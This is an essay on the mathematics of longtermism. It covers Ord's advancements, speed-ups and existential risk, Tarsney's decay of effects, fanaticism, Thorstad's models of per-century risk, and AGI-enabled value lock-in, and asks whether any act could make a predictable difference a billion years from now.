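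A **speed-up** squeezes the curve horizontally by a factor γ. For example, γ would be 1.01 if a new way of organising society achieved in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Ord considers the agricultural and industrial revolutions to be large speed-ups compared with what came before. With a fixed end date, a speed-up is worth having only if the value at the end is higher than the average value over the whole period. On a long plateau the two are almost equal, so a 1% speed-up in the example adds only about 4,900 units, all of them from reaching the plateau 99 years early.

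A **gain** raises the curve by the same amount, δ*v*, at every moment. Saving a species or a painting from permanent destruction would count as a gain to someone who thinks that having it twice as long is worth twice as much. A gain of 0.01, or 1% of today's value, adds 10<sup>7</sup> units over a billion years.

An **enhancement** multiplies every moment's value by γ. Better moral values would do this if they made people act a little better from then on. An enhancement of 1% adds one unit a year on the plateau, or 10<sup>9</sup> units in all. A gain or enhancement counts only as temporary if somebody else would have made it later.

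A **reduction in near-term existential risk** makes the curve more likely to be realized without changing it. Ord simplifies the risk to a single gamble at time 0, after which the future is worth *V* or roughly nothing. If an act raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, it multiplies that chance by 81/80 = 1.0125, and he values the act at 0.0125 × *V*, or 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> units.

One percentage point of 10<sup>11</sup> is 10<sup>9</sup>, but Ord's figure is 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> because he divides every expected value by 0.8, the probability that humanity survives. All the other changes pay off only if humanity survives, so their expected values include this factor. Before the division, the enhancement is worth 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> units and the one-year advancement 79 units. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't affect the ranking.

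| Change | New trajectory | Value added | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end | *v*(*t* + δ*t*) | (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)δ*t* | One year: 99 |
| Speed-up, fixed end | *v*(γ*t*) | (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>avg</sub>)(1 − 1/γ)τ | 1%: about 4,900 |
| Gain | *v*(*t*) + δ*v* | τδ*v* | 0.01: 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Enhancement | γ*v*(*t*) | (γ − 1)*v*<sub>avg</sub>τ | 1%: 10<sup>9</sup> |
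| Better odds of survival | *v*(*t*), γ times as likely | (γ − 1)*v*<sub>avg</sub>τ | 80% to 81%: 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

These rows don't compare equal efforts, since a year of advancement may be much harder to achieve than a 1% change in something else. It is better to compare the year with the small change in the odds of survival that would be worth as much. In the example, a one-year advancement is worth as much as making survival more likely by one part in a billion. For a future of a million years, Ord puts the figure at roughly one part in a million, and thinks this would be much easier to achieve than the one-year advancement. His view is a judgement about what people can do and doesn't follow from the algebra, but it's hard to dispute when a billion years are at stake.

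The philosopher William MacAskill objected to Ord's wording because a 20% existential risk doesn't mean an 80% chance of survival. Humanity could survive an existential catastrophe but lose most of its potential. Ord's formula can account for this. If the ruined future kept a tenth of the good future's value, preventing it would be worth 10% less than preventing extinction. If the ruined future had a value of −100 a year, as bad as the good future is good, preventing it would be worth twice as much as preventing extinction. The value of an act therefore depends on which catastrophe it prevents.

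### When progress also brings the end forward

An asteroid or the death of the Sun would end humanity on the same date however advanced people were. But if people are going to invent a technology that destroys them, speeding up all invention by a year would make that technology arrive a year earlier too. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord also lists nuclear war, running out of resources, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence as endings that progress could bring closer.

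If the end also comes δ*t* earlier, the new future skips A, runs through B, and stops without reaching C. The advancement is worth −A, or about −*v*<sub>0</sub>δ*t*, which is −1 for one year in the example. Humanity reaches every later stage sooner and spends just as long at each, but loses one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. Only someone who thinks the world's value is negative today, perhaps because of the suffering of farmed animals, should be glad to skip the year.

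Speed-ups do far worse. If everything happens 1% faster, including the end, humanity spends about 1% less time at every level of value, a loss of about 990 million units in the example.

Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models often run forever. If the curve never ends, there is always more of it to pull forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never falls due.

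Ord takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, but even a small chance that the end date is fixed can make advancing progress worthwhile on average. If *p* is that chance, the expected value of a one-year advancement is *p* × *v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as today's, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to break even. In the example, 1% is enough. Someone who thinks that advancing progress is bad on balance must therefore be almost certain that human activity will set the date, or doubt that the future will be that much better than the present.

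Progress could also change the end date gradually. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic model of advanced AI, the risk of extinction at each moment is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a constant percentage rate, the risk rises linearly, so extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth shortens humanity's expected lifespan. Whether faster growth is worth the shorter lifespan depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value for people. If it loses value quickly, the planner in the model accepts hardly any extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. But the model discounts the future, so this conclusion doesn't carry over to claims about effects a billion years later.

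More hopefully, advancing progress by a year could also let humanity skip a year of danger. Ord infers from the fossil record that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year. If the risk is at that upper limit and later technology will remove it, reaching that technology a year sooner would be worth a hundred-thousandth of the whole future. That is a million units in the example, or about ten thousand times the 99 that the advancement adds directly. But progress can also add risk. If having one year less to prepare for some new weapon raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, humanity is a million units worse off. Ord suspects that progress has so far created more extinction risk than existed naturally.

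He would therefore rather ask which kinds of progress to advance. Defensive technologies and collective wisdom might reduce existential risk, and moral progress might improve the values that guide the future. He admits the uncomfortable implication that if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing everything, and there may be a case for delaying some science and technology. He is comparing progress with slightly earlier progress, not with stagnation, which would follow a different curve, so his argument doesn't show that humanity would be better off standing still.

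### What is still different after a billion years

In the example, all 99 extra units come in the first ten thousand years, while the curves are climbing. Throughout the climb, the advanced curve is 0.0099 higher than the other, and 10,000 × 0.0099 is 99. After that, the two futures have equal value at every date, and shortly before the billionth year both curves have a height of 100. C appeared to come at the end only because the derivation lined up the two curves by stage of progress rather than by date.

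"A large difference a billion years later" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the world is in a better state at that date, or that the total up to that date is higher. If totals count, almost every good deed makes some difference, because the life of someone saved from a famine this year stays in the total forever, and the only question left is how big a difference must be to count as large. Comparing states fits Yudkowsky's deck of cards better, since the speed of dealing makes no difference there.

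On that reading, the advancement fails the definition even though it does some good. The gain leaves the world at 100.01 instead of 100, and the enhancement leaves it at 101. The extra percentage point of survival probability leaves it at 100 instead of 0, but only in one case out of a hundred. All three make a difference a billion years later, but any of these differences may be too small to qualify. In expectation, the improvement from 80% to 81% is the same size as Yudkowsky's one-point card, which fails his test.

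It is easier for an act to change the far future than to change how good that future is. Advancing progress by a year would probably have large chaotic effects, as Ord acknowledges, and might well change who is alive in every later century. Someone claiming that the act is pivotal would still have to show that it makes the later world predictably better.

An advancement is worth more if the curve is still rising after a billion years. If value grew by 1% a year for ever, being a year ahead would make every later moment 1% better, as an enhancement would. But after a billion years of such growth, the value would be a number with more than four million digits, and Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially for so long. He suggests it is more plausible that value grows with the cube of time, because a civilisation's territory would grow that fast if it spread through space in all directions.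 On that curve, a one-year lead would make the world only three parts in a billion better after a billion years.

### The cost of delay

A delay is the reverse of an advancement, so a one-year delay with a fixed end date loses 99 units in the example. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for about 10<sup>14</sup> human lives, even if all the settlers are ordinary biological people.

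Despite this apparent argument for hurrying, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling galaxies sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The example gives a similar figure, since raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 1.25 × 10<sup>9</sup> units, which equals the loss from about 12.6 million years of delay at 99 units a year.

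That only works if waiting is safe. If humanity runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction in each year of waiting, the added danger cancels the benefit after about 1,240 years. At 1 in 1,000 a year, it does so after about twelve years. Someone who proposes a delay as a pivotal act therefore has to say how dangerous the extra years would be, which can't be worked out from the millions of years in Bostrom's conclusion.

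His conclusion also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom recognised that someone who cares only about people already alive has a stronger reason to want speed, since those people may die before the benefits arrive. An online reference entry for effective altruists, *speeding up development*, describes a similar split between those who argue for faster development because every delay causes astronomical waste and those who reply that where humanity ends up matters more than how fast it gets there.

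Delay also permanently shrinks the part of the universe we can reach, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of range. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Next year, that radius will be about one light year shorter. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. This amounts to three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

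| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach. The percentages are much the same for any ship faster than about 2% of the speed of light, although slower ships can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with.

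In *The precipice* (2020), Ord denied that these losses call for a "grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the share of humanity's potential that disappears each year. A year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the journey safer, the ships faster or the resulting civilisation better by one part in 5 billion. For instance, ships that were 1% faster could reach about 3% more space, which would make up for a delay of more than a hundred million years. This argument seems right for anyone who thinks that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies settled. It wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that losing three galaxies is terrible however many remain. The definition of a pivotal act leaves open whether a "large" effect is measured in galaxies or in shares.

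After a billion years, the lost galaxies would make almost no difference, because they lie at the edge of what is reachable and ships setting out today would take tens of billions of years to get near them. By then, a civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light could have settled at most one part in 4,500 of the space it could ever reach. Starting a year late would leave its frontier one light year further back and reduce its territory by about three parts in a billion.

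These figures assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. That is the standard model, and it fits the evidence Ord reviewed, but he doesn't consider it settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the limits might not exist, in which case delay wouldn't cause this loss.

### Where the formulas stop working

Ord built the framework for small changes, but a pivotal act is supposed to make a large one. Yudkowsky's pivotal card raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%. A judge who puts that straight into the survival formula gets γ = 9 and a benefit of 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> units, eight times *V*, the value of the entire future. This is too high because Ord divides out the original 10% chance, and multiplying by it gives the correct expected benefit of 8 × 10<sup>10</sup>. For a large change in the odds, it's safer to skip the normalisation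 and multiply *V* by the change in probability, which is 0.8 here.

Large acts also tend to have several effects at once. A permanent world government might improve the odds of survival, slow progress and lower the plateau. Ord gives a general formula that shifts and stretches the curve in every direction together, but he suspects that the separate changes are more useful, because the combined formula makes it hard to see what produces the result.

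The basic method also leaves out uncertainty, apart from the single gamble at the start. It compares two particular curves, but nobody knows which curve the future will follow. Plugging in averages can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the future has an even chance of being short and poor, with a million years at a value of 1, or long and rich, with a billion years at 100. Its expected value is about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> units. Multiplying the average height of the two curves by their average length gives only about half that, because it ignores that the long future is also the rich one. A judge should calculate the value of each possible future separately, then average the results. Even that fails for some distributions, because very long futures, though unlikely, can make the expected value infinite.

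Each of the five results assumes that the effect lasts until humanity ends. The permanent 1% enhancement adds a billion units, but a 1% enhancement that lasts only for the next thousand years adds about 60, less than the one-year advancement does.

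## Estimating how long the difference will last

To estimate how long an effect will last, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, studied acts that try to move the world into a better state and keep it there. The better state might be one in which civilisation exists, or one in which some group has legal rights. The expected value of such an act depends on four conditions:

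- Importance: at any given time, the world is much better in the good state than in the opposite one.
- Tractability: the act makes the good state significantly more likely at some future time.
- Persistence: once the world is in the good state, it tends to stay there.
- Complement persistence: without the act, the world would have stayed in the opposite state.

An effect can easily persist without benefiting anyone. Somebody who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it wouldn't have been there otherwise. Complement persistence, or how long the change would have taken to happen without the act, is easier to overlook. If a country adopts a good constitution a century earlier than it otherwise would have, it gains only a century of good government, even if the constitution lasts for ever.

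Tarsney focuses on the two kinds of persistence because doubts about them count against long-term projects in particular. Doubts about whether people can change the world much, or whether apparent improvements really help, apply equally to a health programme.

### How an effect fades

Suppose the world is always in either the good state or the opposite one. When it is in the good state, it has a constant chance *a* per year of leaving, and when it is in the opposite state, it has a constant chance *b* per year of returning. Let *x* be the probability of the good state at time *t* if somebody performs the act, and *y* the probability if nobody does. Then

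d*x*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *x*) − *ax*

d*y*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *y*) − *ay*

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = −(*a* + *b*)(*x* − *y*).

The difference therefore shrinks at the rate *r* = *a* + *b*. If the act changes the probability by *p* at the start, it changes it by *p*e<sup>−*rt*</sup> after *t* years. With or without the act, the probability approaches *b*/(*a* + *b*) in the long run.

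Suppose, using invented numbers, that good constitutions last 500 years on average, and that countries without one adopt one after 250 years on average. Then *a* is 0.002, *b* is 0.004 and *r* is 0.006. Half the effect of introducing a constitution is gone after 116 years, and only 0.25% is left after a thousand. Making the constitution indestructible would only reduce *r* to 0.004, and half the effect would still be gone after 173 years, because other countries would still adopt good constitutions.

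Tarsney reaches the same law by counting nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the act succeeded. If the act was meant to save civilisation, such events include a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation and the arrival of a replacement civilisation after humanity has died out. The nullification rate *r* is the expected number of these events per year, and e<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the probability that none has happened by time *t*.

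After a billion years, about 0.005% of the original effect is left if *r* is 10<sup>−8</sup> per year, 37% if it is 10<sup>−9</sup>, and 90% if it is 10<sup>−10</sup>. Yudkowsky's pivotal card raises the chance of a good outcome by 80 percentage points, which would shrink to 0.004, 29 and 72 points at those three rates. For half of any effect to last that long, nullifying events must happen less than once every 1.4 billion years.

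### A million dollars for survival

Tarsney tests the law on the case of a philanthropist with $1 million to spend. A health programme that supplies vitamin A saves a life for about $3,000. If each life saved means 30 more years of healthy life, the money buys 10,000 such years, an amount he calls one valon. The philanthropist could instead spend the money on reducing existential risk, for example through research on pandemics.

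He estimates the effect of the second option from humanity's total labour. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would work 10<sup>16</sup> hours in the next thousand years. He assumes that devoting all of it to survival would raise the chance of surviving the millennium by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He deliberately makes this estimate far too pessimistic, since early efforts should achieve more than average ones.

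His cubic growth model assumes that people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the grant is

*p* ∫ (*v*<sub>e</sub> + *v*<sub>s</sub>*n*(*st*)) e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*,

where *t* starts in a thousand years' time, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the value per year on Earth, *v*<sub>s</sub> is the value per year around each settled star, *s* is the speed of settlement, and *n* is the number of stars within the distance travelled. Tarsney sets *v*<sub>e</sub> at 600,000 valons, roughly the present level, and *v*<sub>s</sub> at 30,000, which corresponds to 300 million people with happy lives. He puts 200 billion stars in the Milky Way and 200 trillion in the Virgo Supercluster, and stops the calculation after 10<sup>14</sup> years, when the last stars burn out.

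The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the value of the grant is very sensitive to the nullification rate, *r*. While settlement stays within the Milky Way, making *r* ten times lower makes the grant about 10,000 times more valuable. The grant is worth more than the health programme if *r* is below about 1.35 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per year, or one event every 7,400 years.

The steady state model assumes that people never settle other stars, and that civilisation ends when the Earth becomes uninhabitable in 500 million years. Under this model, the grant wins only if *r* is below about 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years. Even with no nullifying events, it is worth only six valons. Using the recent climate models in which land plants survive for at least another 1.35 billion years would raise this maximum to about 16 valons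 but hardly change the threshold for *r*.

| *r* per year | Effect left after 10<sup>9</sup> years | Value with settlement (valons) | 99% of that value arrives within | Value without settlement (valons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | practically none | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 0.00012 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | practically none | 33,200 | 1 million years | 0.0012 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | practically none | 4.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 5.6 million years | 0.012 |
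| 10<sup>−7</sup> | practically none | 1.15 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 58 million years | 0.12 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1 billion years | 1.2 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 37% | 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 billion years | 4.7 |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 90% | 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 100 billion years | 5.9 |

For *r* = 10<sup>−7</sup>, Tarsney prints 1.45 × 10<sup>9</sup> valons and 83 million years, but his own parameters give the figures in the table.

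### When the billionth year matters

At a rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>, the grant does as much good as 33,000 health programmes, and 99% of that good arrives within about a million years. Its effect has disappeared by the billionth year, so the grant isn't pivotal. Only about 1% of the value comes after the billionth year if *r* is 10<sup>−8</sup>, but about 98% does if *r* is 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The values with settlement in the bottom rows are too high. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light leave the Virgo Supercluster after 550 million years, but the model assumes the same density of stars beyond it and ignores the expansion of space. This doesn't matter for Tarsney's purpose, because the grant is worth more than the health programme long before then.

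The grant also beats the health programme much more easily if *p* is less pessimistic. Tarsney mentions an estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which makes *p* about 10<sup>−7</sup> for $1 million. The grant then does more good than the health programme even if nobody leaves the Earth, as long as *r* is below about 6% per year. Proving that a project does more good than the health programme therefore shows almost nothing about its effects in a billion years.

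The rate also depends on what the act is meant to change. Tarsney suspects it is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. He sees some reason to care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions, but thinks this is far from settled.

In a 2022 critique of a draft of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry pointed out that the model starts counting nullifying events only after a thousand years. Anyone who doubts that effects last will doubt that this one lasts through the first millennium. The objection is a good one, because *p* is supposed to be the change in the odds that remains at the end of that period. One pessimistic estimate puts humanity's chance of surviving the next century at 50%. If the risk stayed that high, only about a thousandth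 of an act's immediate effect on survival would remain after ten centuries. A judge should therefore ask for the effect after a thousand years, or apply the decay law from the start.

### Not knowing the rate

Nobody knows *r*. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to assume it will be below 1% per year in the far future, but he sees no clear reason to rule out 10<sup>−20</sup>. Putting a single best guess into the formula can give a badly wrong result.

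A judge who is unsure how fast an effect decays should average the share that survives under each possible rate, rather than calculate survival from the average rate. Suppose the judge gives a 99% probability to an annual decay rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and a 1% probability to 10<sup>−10</sup>. The average rate is about 9.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which would leave almost nothing after a billion years. But if the rate is really 10<sup>−10</sup>, 90% of the effect remains, so the expected share is 1% of 90%, or about 0.9%.

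After about 4.6 million years, the low rate, which began with a probability of only 1%, accounts for more than half of the expected effect. A long time without a nullifying event is evidence that such events are rare. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore has the same result as a rate that falls over time, and in the very long run the lowest rate that the judge takes seriously matters most.

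This strengthens the case for calling an act pivotal, but perhaps not by enough. With these probabilities, the card that adds 80 points today adds only 0.72 points in expectation in the billionth year, less than the one point added by the card that Yudkowsky refuses to call pivotal. If the judge gave the low rate a probability of 50%, the 80-point card would add 36 points in expectation in that year. Someone who claims that an act is pivotal therefore needs to argue that a very low rate is reasonably likely, not merely possible.

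Tarsney can defend the grant with much weaker assumptions. He assumes that space settlement has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and that, if it does, there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is 10<sup>−6</sup> or lower. These two assumptions make the grant worth about 47 valons. When he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround their stars with computers that run the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup> happy human lives per star, the value rises to more than 10<sup>11</sup> valons.

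That jump depends on Tarsney's assumption that if the computers full of happy lives never appear, the value of settlement averages at least zero. Settled stars could also hold enormous suffering, and an equal chance of equally crowded but miserable stars would cancel the gain. Friedman and colleagues argue that his assumption is hard to justify and makes the case for long-term projects look stronger than it is. A reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of such computers might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>, which would also remove the jump. Tarsney considers this estimate overconfident but admits that such judgements are partly subjective.

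### Relying on tiny probabilities

Nearly all of the 10<sup>11</sup> valons come from a scenario that combines settlement, stability and vast numbers of simulated people. Tarsney gives this combination a probability of one in a trillion. The grant has a 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, so the two probabilities multiply to about 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>. To take that chance, the philanthropist would forgo the health programme, which would save about 333 lives.

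Philosophers call the willingness to do this fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, however small a probability is and however large a certain benefit is, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or give the money to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives, so it has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

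Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

One of his arguments starts from the claim that saving 10<sup>10</sup> lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again seems to give a better gamble still, if the number of lives grows enough. After about 32 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone has fallen to 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

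A person can avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting one of its steps, and Wilkinson concedes that the step might not seem like much to give up. He therefore argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let comparisons between gambles change when every payoff grows by the same factor, or let them depend on absurdly small differences in probability.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory must deny transitivity. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing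 but argues that they are untenable in full generality.

The philosopher Nick Smith, a critic of fanaticism, argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible rule must let them treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule about what to ignore would need a margin of error too, that this margin would need its own margin, and so on until people could ignore everything.

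Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value produces good results only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a gamble like this one. Wilkinson answers that many different people make moral decisions, so their long shots can succeed collectively. This answer works better for independent gambles than for gambles on the survival of humanity. If the nullification rate turns out to be high, every grant that relied on a low rate will have no lasting effect, however many people made one. Monton's objection therefore still largely applies here.

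Fanaticism applies to disasters too. Russell (2021) describes this in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*: for any bad outcome, a tiny risk of some great enough catastrophe would be worse. Someone who justifies an act by a one-in-a-trillion chance of a magnificent future also has to count a one-in-a-trillion chance that the act ruins the future.

The definition of a pivotal act avoids part of this problem. The grant has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome because $1 million is a tiny share of humanity's effort, but a pivotal act should change the odds a lot. If it changes them by 80 percentage points, and the judge assigns a 10% probability to a very low nullification rate, taking the claim seriously doesn't require fanaticism. It does if the judge assigns that low rate a probability of one in a trillion, however impressive the act looks today.

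### What one safe century is worth

People who worry about existential risk often think that it is very high, perhaps 20% per century, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because protecting one century is worth little if the centuries after it are also dangerous.

In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *c*, and humanity has the same risk of extinction, *q*, in each. If humanity reaches the end of this century, the expected value of that century and everything after it is *c*/*q*. At a risk of 20%, this is only five centuries' worth. Now suppose an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *q* to (1 − *f*)*q*, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of survival rises by *fq*, so the gain is

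*fq* × *c*/*q* = *fc*.

A higher risk gives the act more danger to remove but also makes the future shorter, and these two effects cancel out. Halving the risk for a hundred years is therefore worth half a century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, and removing it completely for that time gains only one century's value.

A future that keeps improving is worth more, but high risk still cuts its value sharply. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. With cubic growth, the reduction is worth about 60 times the present century at 20% risk and about 75 million times at 0.2%.

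Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and a 20% risk, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth adds the value of five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries. Even after the larger cut, humanity would face a 2% risk per century, and its chance of surviving another 100,000 years would be less than one in a hundred million. Thorstad grants that permanently removing all risk would have infinite value in the model, but he knows of no proposal that could do it.

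*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that even a constant extinction risk might be much lower than 0.1% per year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A lower constant risk would make risk reduction more valuable, but a claim about the billionth year would still be untenable, because a constant annual risk of 0.01% makes survival for even a million years practically impossible.

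### The time of perils

The best answer to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls to a low level. Protecting humanity for one century could then be extremely valuable, because it might be enough to get humanity through the period.

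Thorstad accepts that this could work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends, and an act cuts this century's risk by a tenth. He calculates the value of the act in centuries at today's level:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
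|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares the short period to a weekend when someone has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. But if the danger lasts a whole year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and may as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger. The first is that humanity will become wiser. He objects that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by the huge factor required. For instance, a more united world might take the danger more seriously, since each government would consider everyone's safety, not just its own citizens'. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments consider by at most twenty.

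The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed argument. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, the risk may rise for a few centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who expect a high risk worry about technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Societies in the model also divide their resources optimally, whereas each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

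The remaining reason is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, attributes most of the risk to human activity. He puts the total risk over the next century at one in six and all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI able to take over the Earth, and he thinks someone who released a deadly pathogen here could probably get it to another planet. Settlements many light years away might give better protection, but people won't have spread that far for many millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period.

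These objections show that the time of perils is uncertain, but they do not disprove it. If a judge gives a 10% probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expects the danger to continue, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. As with *r*, nearly all of this value comes from the unlikely safe future.

Even in Thorstad's safest world, the risk is far too high for a pivotal act's effect to last a billion years. A risk of 0.01% per century is about 10<sup>−6</sup> per year, which would leave practically none of the effect. To keep 37% of it, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower, about one in ten million per century, even if nothing else could nullify the effect.

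*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. That seems reasonable, and it gives the lower rates some weight. But a judge can't use the probability of survival as the probability that an act's effect will last. If another civilisation would replace humanity within ten million years of its extinction, *r* is at least 10<sup>−7</sup>, and saving humanity today makes practically no difference to whether a civilisation exists in a billion years.

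## Finding what could hold a result in place for a billion years

The effect of a pivotal act has to last for about a billion years. No institution has lasted anywhere near that long, so anyone who claims that an act is pivotal has to explain what would stop later people, or nature, from undoing it.

Human extinction is the easiest case because it lasts without anyone enforcing it and leaves nobody to reverse it, although another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place. Preventing extinction is less permanent, because humanity can survive this century and still die out in the next.

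Most good results need upkeep of this kind. A ban on a weapon lasts while somebody enforces it, and a constitution lasts while officials obey it. In the past, the people who did this work died, changed their minds or lost wars. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that AGI could do the work for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they say little about how likely this is to happen.

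### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. They judge uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and treats only things like the weather as random. People today know much less than this observer, so they can sensibly give an institution a 50% chance of being one the observer would expect to last.

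Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to leave that range. It doesn't have to be permanent, so it would still count if aliens ended it after a billion years.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. It is often unclear for whom change must be impossible. A ruler who could repeal a law but never will has settled the matter just as firmly as one who can't. The newer definition covers both rulers, but those who proposed it acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

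MacAskill adopts the definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and points out that a locked-in future can keep changing. If it matters forever whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, then the contest between them locks something in, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically. To be pivotal, an act must also help decide which outcome gets locked in.

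### Storing values without loss

To make values last, people have to record them in enough detail to apply them to new cases. Writing doesn't do this well. For example, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds, such as uploaded people, or AIs that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. Later officials could start up a stored mind and ask it what to do.

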